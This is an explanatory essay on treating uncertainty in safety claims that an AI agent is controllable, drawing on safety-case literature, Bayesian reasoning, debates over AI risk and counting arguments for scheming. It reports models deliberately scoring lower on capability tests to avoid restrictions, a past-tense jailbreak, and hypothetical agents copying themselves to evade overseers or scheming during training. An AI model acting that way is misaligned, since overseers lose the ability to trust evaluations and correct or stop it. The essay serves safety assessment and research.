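# How to treat uncertainty about whether an AI system is controllable when making safety claims

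## What a claim that an AI system is controllable says, and what can be unknown about it

An AI system is controllable when its overseers can stop, correct or contain it whenever they decide to, including when it acts against their wishes. The overseers might be the company that built the system, a customer that runs it, or whoever is on shift when something goes wrong. Interest in controllability has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI obliges developers to assess and mitigate the risk of losing control, and that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical incidents they should report. Somebody therefore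 has to make a claim about control, usually before anyone has put the system to real use and with less evidence than they would like.

### What the word covers

A promise of "no loss of control" means different things depending on how loss of control is defined. The EU Code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the opposite of controllability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, counts only cases where the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent ignores a shutdown command for an afternoon, until an engineer cuts the power to its server, the company has lost control under the Code's definition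 but not under the Report's. Stix and colleagues found the same split across the literature, and they suggest grading incidents by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think most of this literature never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise counts people passively ceding control as a loss of control, along with systems actively undermining it. The narrow definition misses some of these losses. If a firm hands its purchasing to an agent and then lets its purchasing staff go, it may no longer dare to switch the agent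 off, but the agent still counts as controllable because the off switch works. This limitation seems acceptable in a claim about one system, since an assessor can check whether a shutdown command works but can hardly check whether a society still gets what it wants.

Two related ideas, alignment and lack of capability, are easier to confuse with control in practice. A dog may stay out of the road because it is on a lead, because it is obedient, or because it is too lame to get there, and a passer-by sees the same thing each time. The lead corresponds to control, obedience to alignment, and lameness to lack of capability. An AI system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that perfect alignment is sufficient for control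 but not necessary, because a misaligned system may also stay controllable if safety measures are strong enough. They add that how strong the measures must be depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for a very capable one.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between arguments a developer could make that a system will not cause a catastrophe. An inability argument is that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could but would not. These arguments can fail for different reasons. More training or better tools can quickly invalidate an inability argument, while a control argument can survive both and then fail because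 somebody misconfigured a monitor. A long record of good behaviour, which is the evidence developers most often have, bears mainly on whether the system is trustworthy or incapable. It is little evidence that the restrictions would hold if nothing has ever tested them.

### What a safety claim has to contain

"This agent is controllable" is too vague to check. A safety claim is a statement that a named system, in a named setting, will cause a named harm no more often than a stated limit over a stated period. Clymer and colleagues include the same parts in their definition of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. They ask for the full system (models, software and people), the setting it will run in, the time window, the unacceptable outcome, and a threshold for that outcome's probability, "for example, 0.1%". *Safety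 cases at AISI* (2024), from the British government's AI Security Institute, adopts an older definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which also treats a system as safe only "for a given application in a given environment".

A claim that an AI system is controllable is ambiguous unless it specifies the system, the setting and the period. If the "system" is the model alone, the claim doesn't cover the monitoring software or the staff who read its alerts. If the system includes them, replacing the monitor makes a new system that needs a new claim. The setting determines what the model can access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself elsewhere that a customer service chatbot lacks, whatever either is disposed to do. The period matters because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to nearly 1 in 100 over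 a decade, if nothing else changes. Conditions usually do change, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues would require a fresh assessment before anyone extends the period.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

A stated limit is a probability, and the same probability can describe two different conditions. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is 1 in 6. The chance of a six on the first roll is also 1 in 6 for a die drawn blindly from a box of six, where one die has a six on every face and the other five have no sixes. But the chance of ten sixes in a row is about 1 in 60 million with the fair die and still 1 in 6 with the drawn die.

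The fair die shows chance variation, where everyone knows the frequency and only the outcomes vary. With the drawn die, the outcome is settled, but people don't know which die they hold. Uncertainty, in the strict sense, is this lack of knowledge about how a system is or will behave. Risk analysts call chance variation aleatory and lack of knowledge epistemic. Both apply to AI systems. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different days. But whether training has left the model with a tendency to work around its monitors is a fact about that model, which every copy shares and possibly nobody knows. Unlike chance variation, lack of knowledge produces failures that happen together, like the ten sixes, and a good enough look at the die would remove it entirely.

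*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists many sources of uncertainty in systems such as a car's automatic emergency brake: the surroundings the system will meet, the training data, components that behave at random, the hazards, and whether a human can take over in time. The list includes both chance and ignorance, but four sources of ignorance do the most to weaken a claim about control.

The most obvious unknown is how the system behaves in conditions that weren't tested. Clymer and colleagues distinguish two cases. In distribution shift, real use differs from the tests, for example because users collectively try harder than the evaluators did to get around the safeguards. "Black swans" are inputs too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in deployment. Even differences that look trivial can matter. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* got past models'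 safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

An engineer who has tested a bridge at ten tonnes can calculate what will happen at eleven. Test results for an AI model are hard to extend to untested conditions in this way, because the model's internals are opaque. A large model has billions or trillions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input produces a given output. According to the same Report, the techniques for looking inside a model need heavy simplifying assumptions and can mislead, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

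More testing narrows those gaps, unless behaviour changes between test and use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers disagree about how far this happens unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2025, found that the evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, which is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. This was because the methodologically strongest study counted against it, and the studies that supported it could not rule out memorised answers. The Report draws on evidence up to December 2025, so newer models may explain some of the difference.

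Finally, the theory itself can be disputed. According to AISI, researchers disagree widely about whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could plausibly result in human extinction. This dispute matters to an assessor because what a test result means depends on theory. Someone who expects capable models to hide their failings will learn much less from a week of testing that finds no problems than someone who does not, and the results may not settle which of them is right.

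### Three questions that run together

Someone who says "There is no good evidence that this agent is uncontrollable" could mean that the agent probably is controllable, that critics have failed to make a case they had to make, or that the company may as well carry on. The first is about how probable loss of control is, the second about who has the burden of proof, and the third about what people should do in the meantime.

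A judgment about the strength of evidence is easily mistaken for an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all of that property, and produced findings that would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible". This grade describes the direction and quality of the evidence, and they state outright that it is not an estimate of probability, though it can sound like "unlikely". Evidence can be weak because the danger is small or because the experiments were artificial, and they attribute the verdict to the experiments. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous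 properties, so the grade could stay low even if the danger is great.

A low probability does not settle what to do either. Homeowners buy fire insurance even when they think a fire is very unlikely. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence does not justify inaction when the harm may be irreversible, and they recommend sustained investment in better evaluation rather than alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A sensible decision depends on the probability, but also on what is at stake and the consequences of waiting, so two people who agree on the probability can still disagree about who should have to prove what.

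### Bayes' rule in odds form

The question about probability has a standard piece of arithmetic, Bayes' rule, for changing one's mind in step with the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

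A house buyer thinks there is a 20% chance of damp in the walls. A surveyor's meter reads "damp" in 90% of damp houses and in 10% of dry ones. In this house it reads "dry". It gives that reading in 10% of damp houses and 90% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9. The odds of damp fall from 1:4 to 1:36, a chance of about 2.7%. If the meter had read "damp", the ratio would have been 9 and the chance would have risen to about 69%.

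Now suppose the meter is broken and reads "dry" in every house. Both kinds of house are then certain to give that reading, so the ratio is 1 and the buyer's estimate should stay at 20%, however many readings the surveyor takes. The rule is uncontroversial mathematics. When people argue about it, they are nearly always disputing where the starting odds came from or whether anyone knows how often the meter is wrong.

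### A coding agent with a year to run

A company wants to run a coding agent inside its own network for a year, in 1,000,000 sessions. It claims the chance is at most 1 in 1,000 that, during that year, the agent will do something its overseers can neither stop nor reverse, such as copying itself to servers the company cannot reach. This harm is close to a definition by the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state.

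If the sessions are independent and each has the same small probability *p* of such an event, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which is almost exactly 1,000,000 × *p* for numbers this small. The claim requires this chance to be at most 1 in 1,000, so *p* must be at most about 1 in 1,000,000,000. At the company's rate of use, a billion sessions would take a thousand years.

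Treating the sessions like rolls of a fair die assumes that they are independent and have a constant rate. These assumptions are generous, because the same agent runs in every session and any hidden flaw would be present in all of them. The assessors therefore also need to quantify their doubt about whether the agent is controllable at all. Before any testing, they give a 10% chance that it is not, or odds of 1 to 9.

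The 10% is the assessors' estimate of the chance that the agent is uncontrollable. The chance of disaster may be lower, since an uncontrollable agent might go a whole year without doing anything irreversible. Suppose that a controllable agent never causes the event. If an uncontrollable one is certain to cause it within the year, the risk is 1 in 10, a hundred times the company's limit. To meet the limit without lowering the 10%, the assessors would have to believe that an uncontrollable agent had at most a 1% chance of causing the event that year.

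## Deciding whether not knowing counts for safety, against it, or neither

The assessors of the coding agent gave a 10% chance that it is uncontrollable. Suppose they then note that nobody, including the developer, understands how the agent's model works. The company's sales director calls the 10% alarmist, arguing that people who don't understand a system can't predict that it will misbehave. The head of security takes the same note as a reason to double the figure. A statistician on the team would leave the figure unchanged, arguing that the assessors have only learned something about themselves.

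People have argued about this in public for years, mostly in debates over whether advanced AI will wipe out humanity. The stakes there are far larger than those of a runaway coding agent, but the question of how to treat ignorance is nearly the same.

### Doubt as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a well-known version of the sales director's view in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He points out that nobody at the beginning of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and he thinks nobody today, optimist or pessimist, can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely and human extinction as one distant possibility among many. He thinks people get gloomier the longer they reason about AI from a blank slate, because destruction is easier to describe than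 a functioning future. He does not oppose safety research and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea how this will turn out" to "it'll be fine", which Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution.) Alexander says he had trouble finding a strong version of the argument, so he tries several on Cowen's behalf.

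Perhaps Cowen means that inventions have hardly ever threatened everyone, so a forecaster without strong evidence should stay close to that low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There is no base rate for that, and nobody would find this reassuring. Forecasters can always make up a base rate by choosing what to compare with. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry, and the predecessor died out every time. Alexander argues that Cowen has no proof that inventions are the right comparison, just as he has none for his own.

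Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred ways things could go, and is therefore 1% likely. But the hundred scenarios needn't be equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more harmless ones. Cowen's remark that each specific scenario is unlikely has the same problem. It is probably true of each specific way the coding agent might escape its overseers' control. But if there are a hundred such ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is still 10%.

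Alexander's last attempt is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. He compares this to the early weeks of Covid, when doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied this, so there was no evidence that it didn't spread either.

Cowen answered on his blog, in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), that this was a "gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development is happening anyway, and had also ignored China, the value of historical reasoning, and Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for situations in which nobody can attach odds to the outcomes. Most of the reply concerns what to do. If China will carry on regardless, that may be a reason for America not to stop, but it doesn't make the systems safer. Knightian uncertainty is a serious idea and does bear on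 probability, but it also conflicts with Cowen's own wording, because someone who holds that there are no odds to give can't also say that the danger is distant.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) says Cowen has lately been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions an investor could use. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he got from such people was mostly to buy, and that it paid off. It's not obvious that the challenge tests anything, since a company's shares can do well for years while its product gets more dangerous.

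I think there is a better argument for calm in something Cowen says in passing, when he makes fun of nine-part arguments for catastrophe.

If an argument for disaster has nine steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all nine hold is about 13%, so anyone who had treated every step as certain should greatly lower their forecast of disaster. But claims of safety often depend on several steps too. The company's might require that the monitor sees every action, that it flags the bad ones, that staff read the alerts in time, that the shutdown command works, and that no copy is running elsewhere. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about a third. When a step in an argument fails, the conclusion may still be true for another reason, so the forecaster should return to the probability she gave it before she heard the argument,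 which may or may not have been close to zero.

The subject of the forecast also matters. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* objected that Cowen was using the difficulty of predicting a technology's long-term effects to dispute technical arguments about immediate ones. Engineers can say that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. A claim about one agent on one network for one year is much more like the question about the reactor, so Cowen's example of the printing press gives assessors little evidence either way.

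### Doubt as a reason for alarm

The online essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* supports the head of security's position. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches people in all areas. The essay describes a recurring conversation in which Alice gives a high probability of catastrophe and Bob tells her she is overconfident, because people are bad at predicting new technology. In some versions Bob says 0.5% and Alice about 10%, and in others Bob says 10% and Alice 90%. The essay argues that they disagree about what happens when people get things wrong, though they may agree entirely about how unpredictable the future is.

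In a default-success situation, things go right unless several safeguards fail together. The essay's example is modern aviation, where a crash usually takes something like bad weather, a communication failure and a pilot who skips part of the checklist. In a default-failure situation, things go wrong unless people get a great deal right. A new computer program usually crashes the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug doesn't help much because the next bug can crash it again. According to the essay, default-failure also applies to first attempts, such as test launches of rockets, and to systems that a competent adversary is trying to break. Its author thinks AGI fits both descriptions.

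If a project needs ten things to go right and each has a 99% chance of doing so, it fails about 10% of the time. If confidence in each part drops to 90%, the chance of failure rises to 65%. In a system with three independent safeguards, where disaster requires all three to fail, the same drop in confidence raises the chance of disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Doubt raises the estimated risk in both cases, but only the ten-part project becomes likely to fail.

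One analogy is with a company's head of software security who believes that the system is almost certainly insecure. A colleague says, "You don't completely understand the system, so you might be wrong." That is true but not reassuring, because a system that its own security engineers don't understand is probably less secure than one they do.

The essay does allow doubt to lower a very high estimate. It describes a forecaster whose picture of how AI will develop gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, and who knows that this picture is almost certainly wrong in some way. The forecaster thinks most surprises would be bad but a few might help, such as regulation that gives people ten extra years or unexpected progress in understanding what goes on inside models. Each is unlikely, but together they might amount to 10%, which lowers the overall estimate to 90%. The author calls this sketchy and says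 the reduction could reasonably be larger or smaller.

Written out, the step is:

overall risk = (chance the picture is right × 99%) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)

If the picture has a 5% chance of being right, the forecaster can reach an overall risk of 90% only by putting the risk at about 90% in the cases where it is wrong. Someone with the same doubt about the picture who put the risk in those cases at 20% would reach 24% overall. So nearly all of the 90% comes from the belief that surprises are mostly bad. Admitting that a model may be wrong does very little to determine the risk until the forecaster says what is likely to be true instead.

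The essay also argues that 90% is not a much bolder estimate than 10%. The ordinary risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero, so anyone who says 10% has already put a lot of trust in an argument. Going from 1 in a million to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111,000, while going from 10% to 90% takes a ratio of 81. This is correct, but 81 is still a large ratio, the same as the house buyer would get from two independent "damp" readings on the surveyor's meter.

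Several commenters thought the essay assumed what it needed to show. One said that default-failure follows only from a model in which an accident means a superintelligence with a random goal, and that sceptics contest that model. Another compared the debate to a discussion of a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. The doubters are saying that perhaps nobody can make the chemical, or that it wouldn't react, rather than that the bomb might be easy to defuse. The author agreed that the essay alone shouldn't convince a sceptic and said that the case for default-failure has to come from elsewhere.

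This objection seems right, and it applies to the coding agent. Suppose the overseers can cut the agent's network connection, revoke its passwords or switch off its server. If the agent has no tendency to resist, they lose control only when all three measures fail at once, which is default-success. If it is looking for a way round them, it may find one weakness that defeats all three, for example by copying itself to another server before anybody notices. But the assessors were trying to find out whether the agent would do this in the first place. One commenter doubted that AI systems would plan or pursue goals over time, because the systems of the day did not. The spread of agents has weakened that doubt, but it hasn't shown that agents will work against their controls.

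### How much the ignorance itself is worth

The sales director and the head of security are both making a claim about a likelihood ratio, where the evidence is that nobody understands this system.

Suppose people fail to understand 80% of uncontrollable systems and 40% of controllable ones. Failing to understand a system then doubles the odds that it is uncontrollable, from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. This is roughly what the head of security wanted. The reasoning would be that engineers who understand a system can find its flaws and build controls that work.

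If the two percentages are swapped, the ratio is 1/2 and the 10% falls to about 5%. The lower figure could be right. Most people who have never had a brain scan are healthy, partly because doctors send the worrying cases for scans. If developers likewise mostly study the systems that alarm them, the unstudied ones may be mostly harmless. The sales director would need evidence of a pattern like this, and "you can't predict disaster" isn't evidence of one.

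A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the estimate at 10%. This is the neutral position, because not knowing whether a system is controllable is not by itself evidence either way. Such ignorance affects the estimate only when someone combines it with a prior (the estimate before the evidence) or a base rate, and states how common it is among controllable and uncontrollable systems.

There is good reason to think the ratio is close to 1 for large AI models. If all of them are equally opaque, whether or not they are controllable, their opacity can't help anyone tell which ones are controllable, just as the broken damp meter couldn't help anyone detect damp. Whether the assessors should then stay at 10% depends on which systems they based it on. If they were thinking of large language models, the figure already accounts for opacity, and raising it would count the same fact twice. If they based it on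 ordinary software, whose code engineers can read, it doesn't account for opacity, so they have reason to adjust it.

The formula also limits how far a common kind of ignorance can raise an estimate. A probability can't exceed 100%, so if people fail to understand 40% of controllable systems, the ratio can't be more than 2.5, and the 10% can't rise above about 22%, however often people repeat that they don't understand the system. If they fail to understand 80% of controllable systems, the ceiling is about 12%.

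If finding that nobody understands an agent would raise an assessor's estimate that it is uncontrollable, then under Bayes' rule, finding that somebody does must lower it. By the head of security's numbers, people understand 20% of uncontrollable systems and 60% of controllable ones, so learning that somebody understands the agent would lower the estimate from 10% to about 3.6%. The estimates after the two possible findings, weighted by how likely each finding is, average exactly 10%.

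The neutral position is weak because it considers ignorance "by itself", when ignorance usually has a cause that can be excellent evidence. Suppose the assessors don't know what the agent did last Tuesday afternoon because the logs are missing. If 30% of uncontrollable agents would leave such a gap and only 1% of controllable ones would, the likelihood ratio is 30, and the probability that the agent is uncontrollable rises from 10% to 77%. These percentages are as invented as the earlier 80% and 40%, and nobody has a collection of uncontrollable agents from which to measure them. But it is much easier to argue about why some logs are missing than about what ignorance in general implies. So the neutral position is a reasonable place to start, and an assessor should be ready to leave it as soon as someone can explain why the knowledge is missing.

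### Why neutral does not mean 50%

A ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged. Alexander argues that somebody who knows nothing at all should start from 50%. If asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two meaningless words, he says one should answer 50%, and anyone who gives another number needs to argue for it. This applies the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. His answer is in tension with his own criticism of the hundred scenarios, since "yes" and "no" are also just one way of dividing up the possibilities.

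Treating every possibility as equally likely gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided, even when the evidence about the coding agent stays the same. If the possibilities are that the agent will slip out of its overseers' control during the year or that it won't, the chance of losing control is 50%. But the overseers have three ways to stop it, and it escapes only if all of them fail. If each independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of losing control is 12.5%. One could also ask in how many of the year's 1,000,000 sessions the agent will slip its controls. If every whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 is equally likely, the chance that the answer is 0 is less than 1 in a million, so loss of control is practically certain.

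Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies to AI, is a mathematical example of this problem. It concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line from one point on the circle to another) drawn at random. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone says how the chord is chosen, and three ways of choosing it give three different probabilities that it is longer than a side of the triangle. If the two end points are picked at random, the probability is 1/3, because when a corner of the triangle is placed at one end, the chord is longer only if the other end falls on the third of the circle between the opposite corners. If a random point is picked along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2, because the chord is longer only if the point lies in the inner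 half of the radius. If the middle of the chord is picked at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4, because the chord is longer only if its middle falls inside a central circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

This matters for AI because much pessimism about control rests on counting arguments. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the worry that training will produce schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later. In outline, the counting argument is that a model with almost any long-term goal could decide to behave well for now, while a model that behaves well honestly needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore many more ways to be a schemer, so training is more likely to produce one. Carlsmith thinks some version of this argument lies behind most of the others for expecting schemers. He also warns that such arguments can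 go wrong by neglecting the strength of selection in training, which could quickly outweigh the difference in numbers.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the argument with a parody. Networks that learn a general rule have to be fairly specific, they argue, while networks that memorise their training examples can do anything on new ones. Memorisers are therefore far more numerous, so training should nearly always produce a network that is useless on new data. Their counterexample is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that get those 992 right and give any answers elsewhere is about 430 million digits long, and hardly any of those functions can add. Belrose and Pope also cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced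 networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These bad networks often lay close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoided them, so their abundance did not predict what training would produce.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They note that the philosopher Michael Huemer defends a restricted form of it, which applies only to the facts that explain the others. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, one might assign equal probability to each possible goal without having to do the same for each possible behaviour, and then the parody would fail. They reply that a model probably has no separate component that holds a goal, and that talk of its goals is mostly a way of summarising what it does.

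Some replies to their essay agree that counting functions is a mistake, but say the argument should have counted settings of the network's parameters, or weighted each possibility by its simplicity. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so by this count the network should learn to add. One commenter argues that the worry about goals still applies. A very simple goal plus an ability to plan might do as well in training as the intended goal, because a capable planner would see that good behaviour is rewarded. The same commenter accepts that the argument has almost no force if models can't plan in this way.

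Another commenter asks what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is near 60%, even though nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong. This commenter also describes an experiment with a video game in which the coin a model had to collect was always at the right-hand edge during training. The model learned to go right and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Moving the coin around in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed this, although many strange rules would have fitted those rounds equally well.

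The parody shows that counting possible functions is a bad guide if the count ignores how training selects among them, but it doesn't establish Belrose and Pope's conclusion that scheming has a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less". Removing an argument for something leaves the prior as it was, and lowering that prior to nearly zero requires separate evidence. They do offer some. For example, networks seem to favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle cue. But they give these reasons "very briefly" and promise the details for later, so the figure depends on the least developed part of the essay. If the assessors applied it to the coding agent because of the parody alone, they would be making the sales director's mistake.

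*Counting arguments in AI safety* comes close to the neutral position, though it doesn't use that name. Its author says in the comments that counts deserve some weight, but less the further they are from how training really works. For example, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution regularly produces clever animals with legs, because legs are useful to them. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours harmless systems as reliably as evolution favours legs, so confidence in either direction is misplaced.

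### Using a range instead of a number

If 50% is arbitrary and 10% is not much better, the assessors might give a range instead of a single number. They could put the chance that the agent is uncontrollable between 2% and 30%, because they see no good reason to prefer one starting point in that range to another. They can still use Bayes' rule by applying it to every number in the range. With the head of security's likelihood ratio of 2, the range becomes roughly 4% to 46%.

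A range can be enough to decide on a claim. Suppose an uncontrollable agent is certain to do something irreversible within the year. Even the bottom of the assessors' range, 2%, is then twenty times the company's limit of 1 in 1,000, so they can reject the claim without agreeing on a figure. If the range ran from 0.05% to 5%, it would include the limit, and the assessors could not reach a verdict. That may accurately reflect their position, and they would know that they need to narrow the range next.

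A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* objects that this kind of talk is evasive, because people's choices reveal their probabilities. The commenter's example is a bet offered to someone unaffected by the fate of humanity, who would win a billion dollars if AI doesn't kill everyone and lose one cent if it does. Nearly anybody would accept, the commenter argues, so nearly anybody has a probability in mind. But accepting shows only that a person doesn't consider catastrophe 100 billion times likelier than survival, which leaves a very wide range of possible probabilities. The post's author answers that a person can be willing to take lopsided bets but reluctant to take any that are near even. For example, an assessor whose range is 2% to 30% would pay up to $2 for a ticket worth $100 if the agent proves uncontrollable, would sell such a ticket for $30 or more, and would neither buy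 nor sell at prices in between.

Choosing the ends of a range takes as much judgment as choosing a single number, and splitting the difference at 16% brings back the principle of indifference. A range covering everything above 0% and below 100%, which expresses complete ignorance, is worse because it makes learning impossible. Evidence short of proof, say with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, lowers every number in that range, but some numbers start so close to 100% that they fall only to 99% or 99.9%, so the range afterwards still covers everything. Anyone who wants test results to count has to rule out some extreme starting points before testing, and to have a reason for doing so.

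### The prior and the decision

The neutral position doesn't supply that reason. It implies only that the assessors shouldn't move from 10% merely because they don't understand the agent, and the same would be true if they had started from 1% or 60%. They need to compare the agent with other systems, and the choice of comparison can decide the answer, as Alexander's game with inventions and extinct species shows. A company that has run earlier agents for years without trouble will want to use those as the comparison. Its critics will say that the new agent is more capable, and that the earlier ones never had a chance to escape. This dispute is about how similar the agents are, so evidence about them can at least help to settle it.

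This uncertainty doesn't settle whether the company should run the agent either. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that the world is leaving its period of stability anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option. That may or may not be true of civilisation, but a company deciding about one coding agent clearly does have that option, because it can keep its programmers for another year. The columnist Ross Douthat allows that uncertainty might make superintelligent AI more worth fearing, but observes that people have generally restrained a technology only once they knew clearly what they feared. The treaties banning nuclear tests came after Hiroshima. This is plausible as history, but waiting for the first disaster is a bad policy when the harm is irreversible.

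The people who write the claim face a smaller version of the same choice. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calculates the risk from a scheming system by multiplying three probabilities: that the system is able to scheme, that it will scheme if able, and that the result is unacceptable if it does. The paper includes the second probability in the formula but does not use alignment as a core safety argument, because the science is "too nascent". Suppose that the coding agent has a 50% chance of being able to scheme, and that its scheming would get past the safeguards 1% of the time. If the developer may assume that an able agent has only a 5% chance of scheming, the risk is 0.025%, which is within the 0.1% limit. If the developer may assume nothing and must set that probability at 100%, the risk is 0.5% and the claim fails. The developer and the assessors could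 agree that nobody knows the true figure and that 5% is a fair guess, but still disagree about which of them has to produce the evidence for it.

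## Settling who must show what, and how strongly

When nobody knows whether an agent is controllable, a burden of proof determines which side wins the argument over running it. The side with the burden must produce the evidence, and it loses if it doesn't. Courts have used such rules for centuries, and lawyers distinguish several meanings of the phrase.

Suppose a driver sues a garage because she thinks its mechanic ruined her gearbox. She has to bring some evidence, such as a report from another mechanic, or the judge will dismiss the case before hearing from the garage. Lawyers call this the burden of production. She also has to convince the judge by the end of the trial, which is the burden of persuasion, and she loses if he is still undecided. The standard of proof is how strongly she has to convince him. In an American civil case, her claim usually needs only to be more likely true than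 not, whereas a prosecutor in a criminal case has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The two burdens can fall on different people. If only the garage has the repair records, the judge can order it to hand them over, but the driver still has to persuade the judge. The default outcome also isn't a finding of fact. A judge who rules for the garage because the evidence is thin hasn't concluded that the mechanic was careful. Similarly, a company that runs an agent because nobody proved it dangerous hasn't learned that the agent is controllable.

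### How the same 5% can pass or fail

Suppose the assessors review the coding agent and lower their probability that it is uncontrollable from 10% to 5%, and the company and its critics both accept the new figure. If we again assume that an uncontrollable agent is certain to cause the disaster within the year, the risk for the year is also 5%.

If the company must show that this risk is at most 0.1%, the agent doesn't run, because the estimate is 50 times too high. If a critic must show that disaster is more likely than not, the agent runs, because the estimate is far below 50%. The two rules give opposite answers for any estimate between 0.1% and 50%. The assessors' earlier range of 2% to 30% lies within that gap, so no amount of narrowing it would have settled whether the agent should run.

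Once everyone accepts the 5%, the outcome depends on the standard, not on who has the burden. A company that only had to show its agent was more likely controllable than not would easily meet that standard with 95%, while a critic who only had to show a risk above 0.1% would get the agent stopped. Who has the burden matters more when the evidence doesn't exist yet. A company that has to show safety has a reason to pay for tests, but it may prefer not to test if critics have to show danger instead.

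One can derive a standard from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the harm from running an agent that turns out to be uncontrollable, *D* the cost of holding back one that would have been fine, and *p* the chance that it is uncontrollable. Running the agent costs *p* × *L* on average, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. Running is the cheaper choice when:

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

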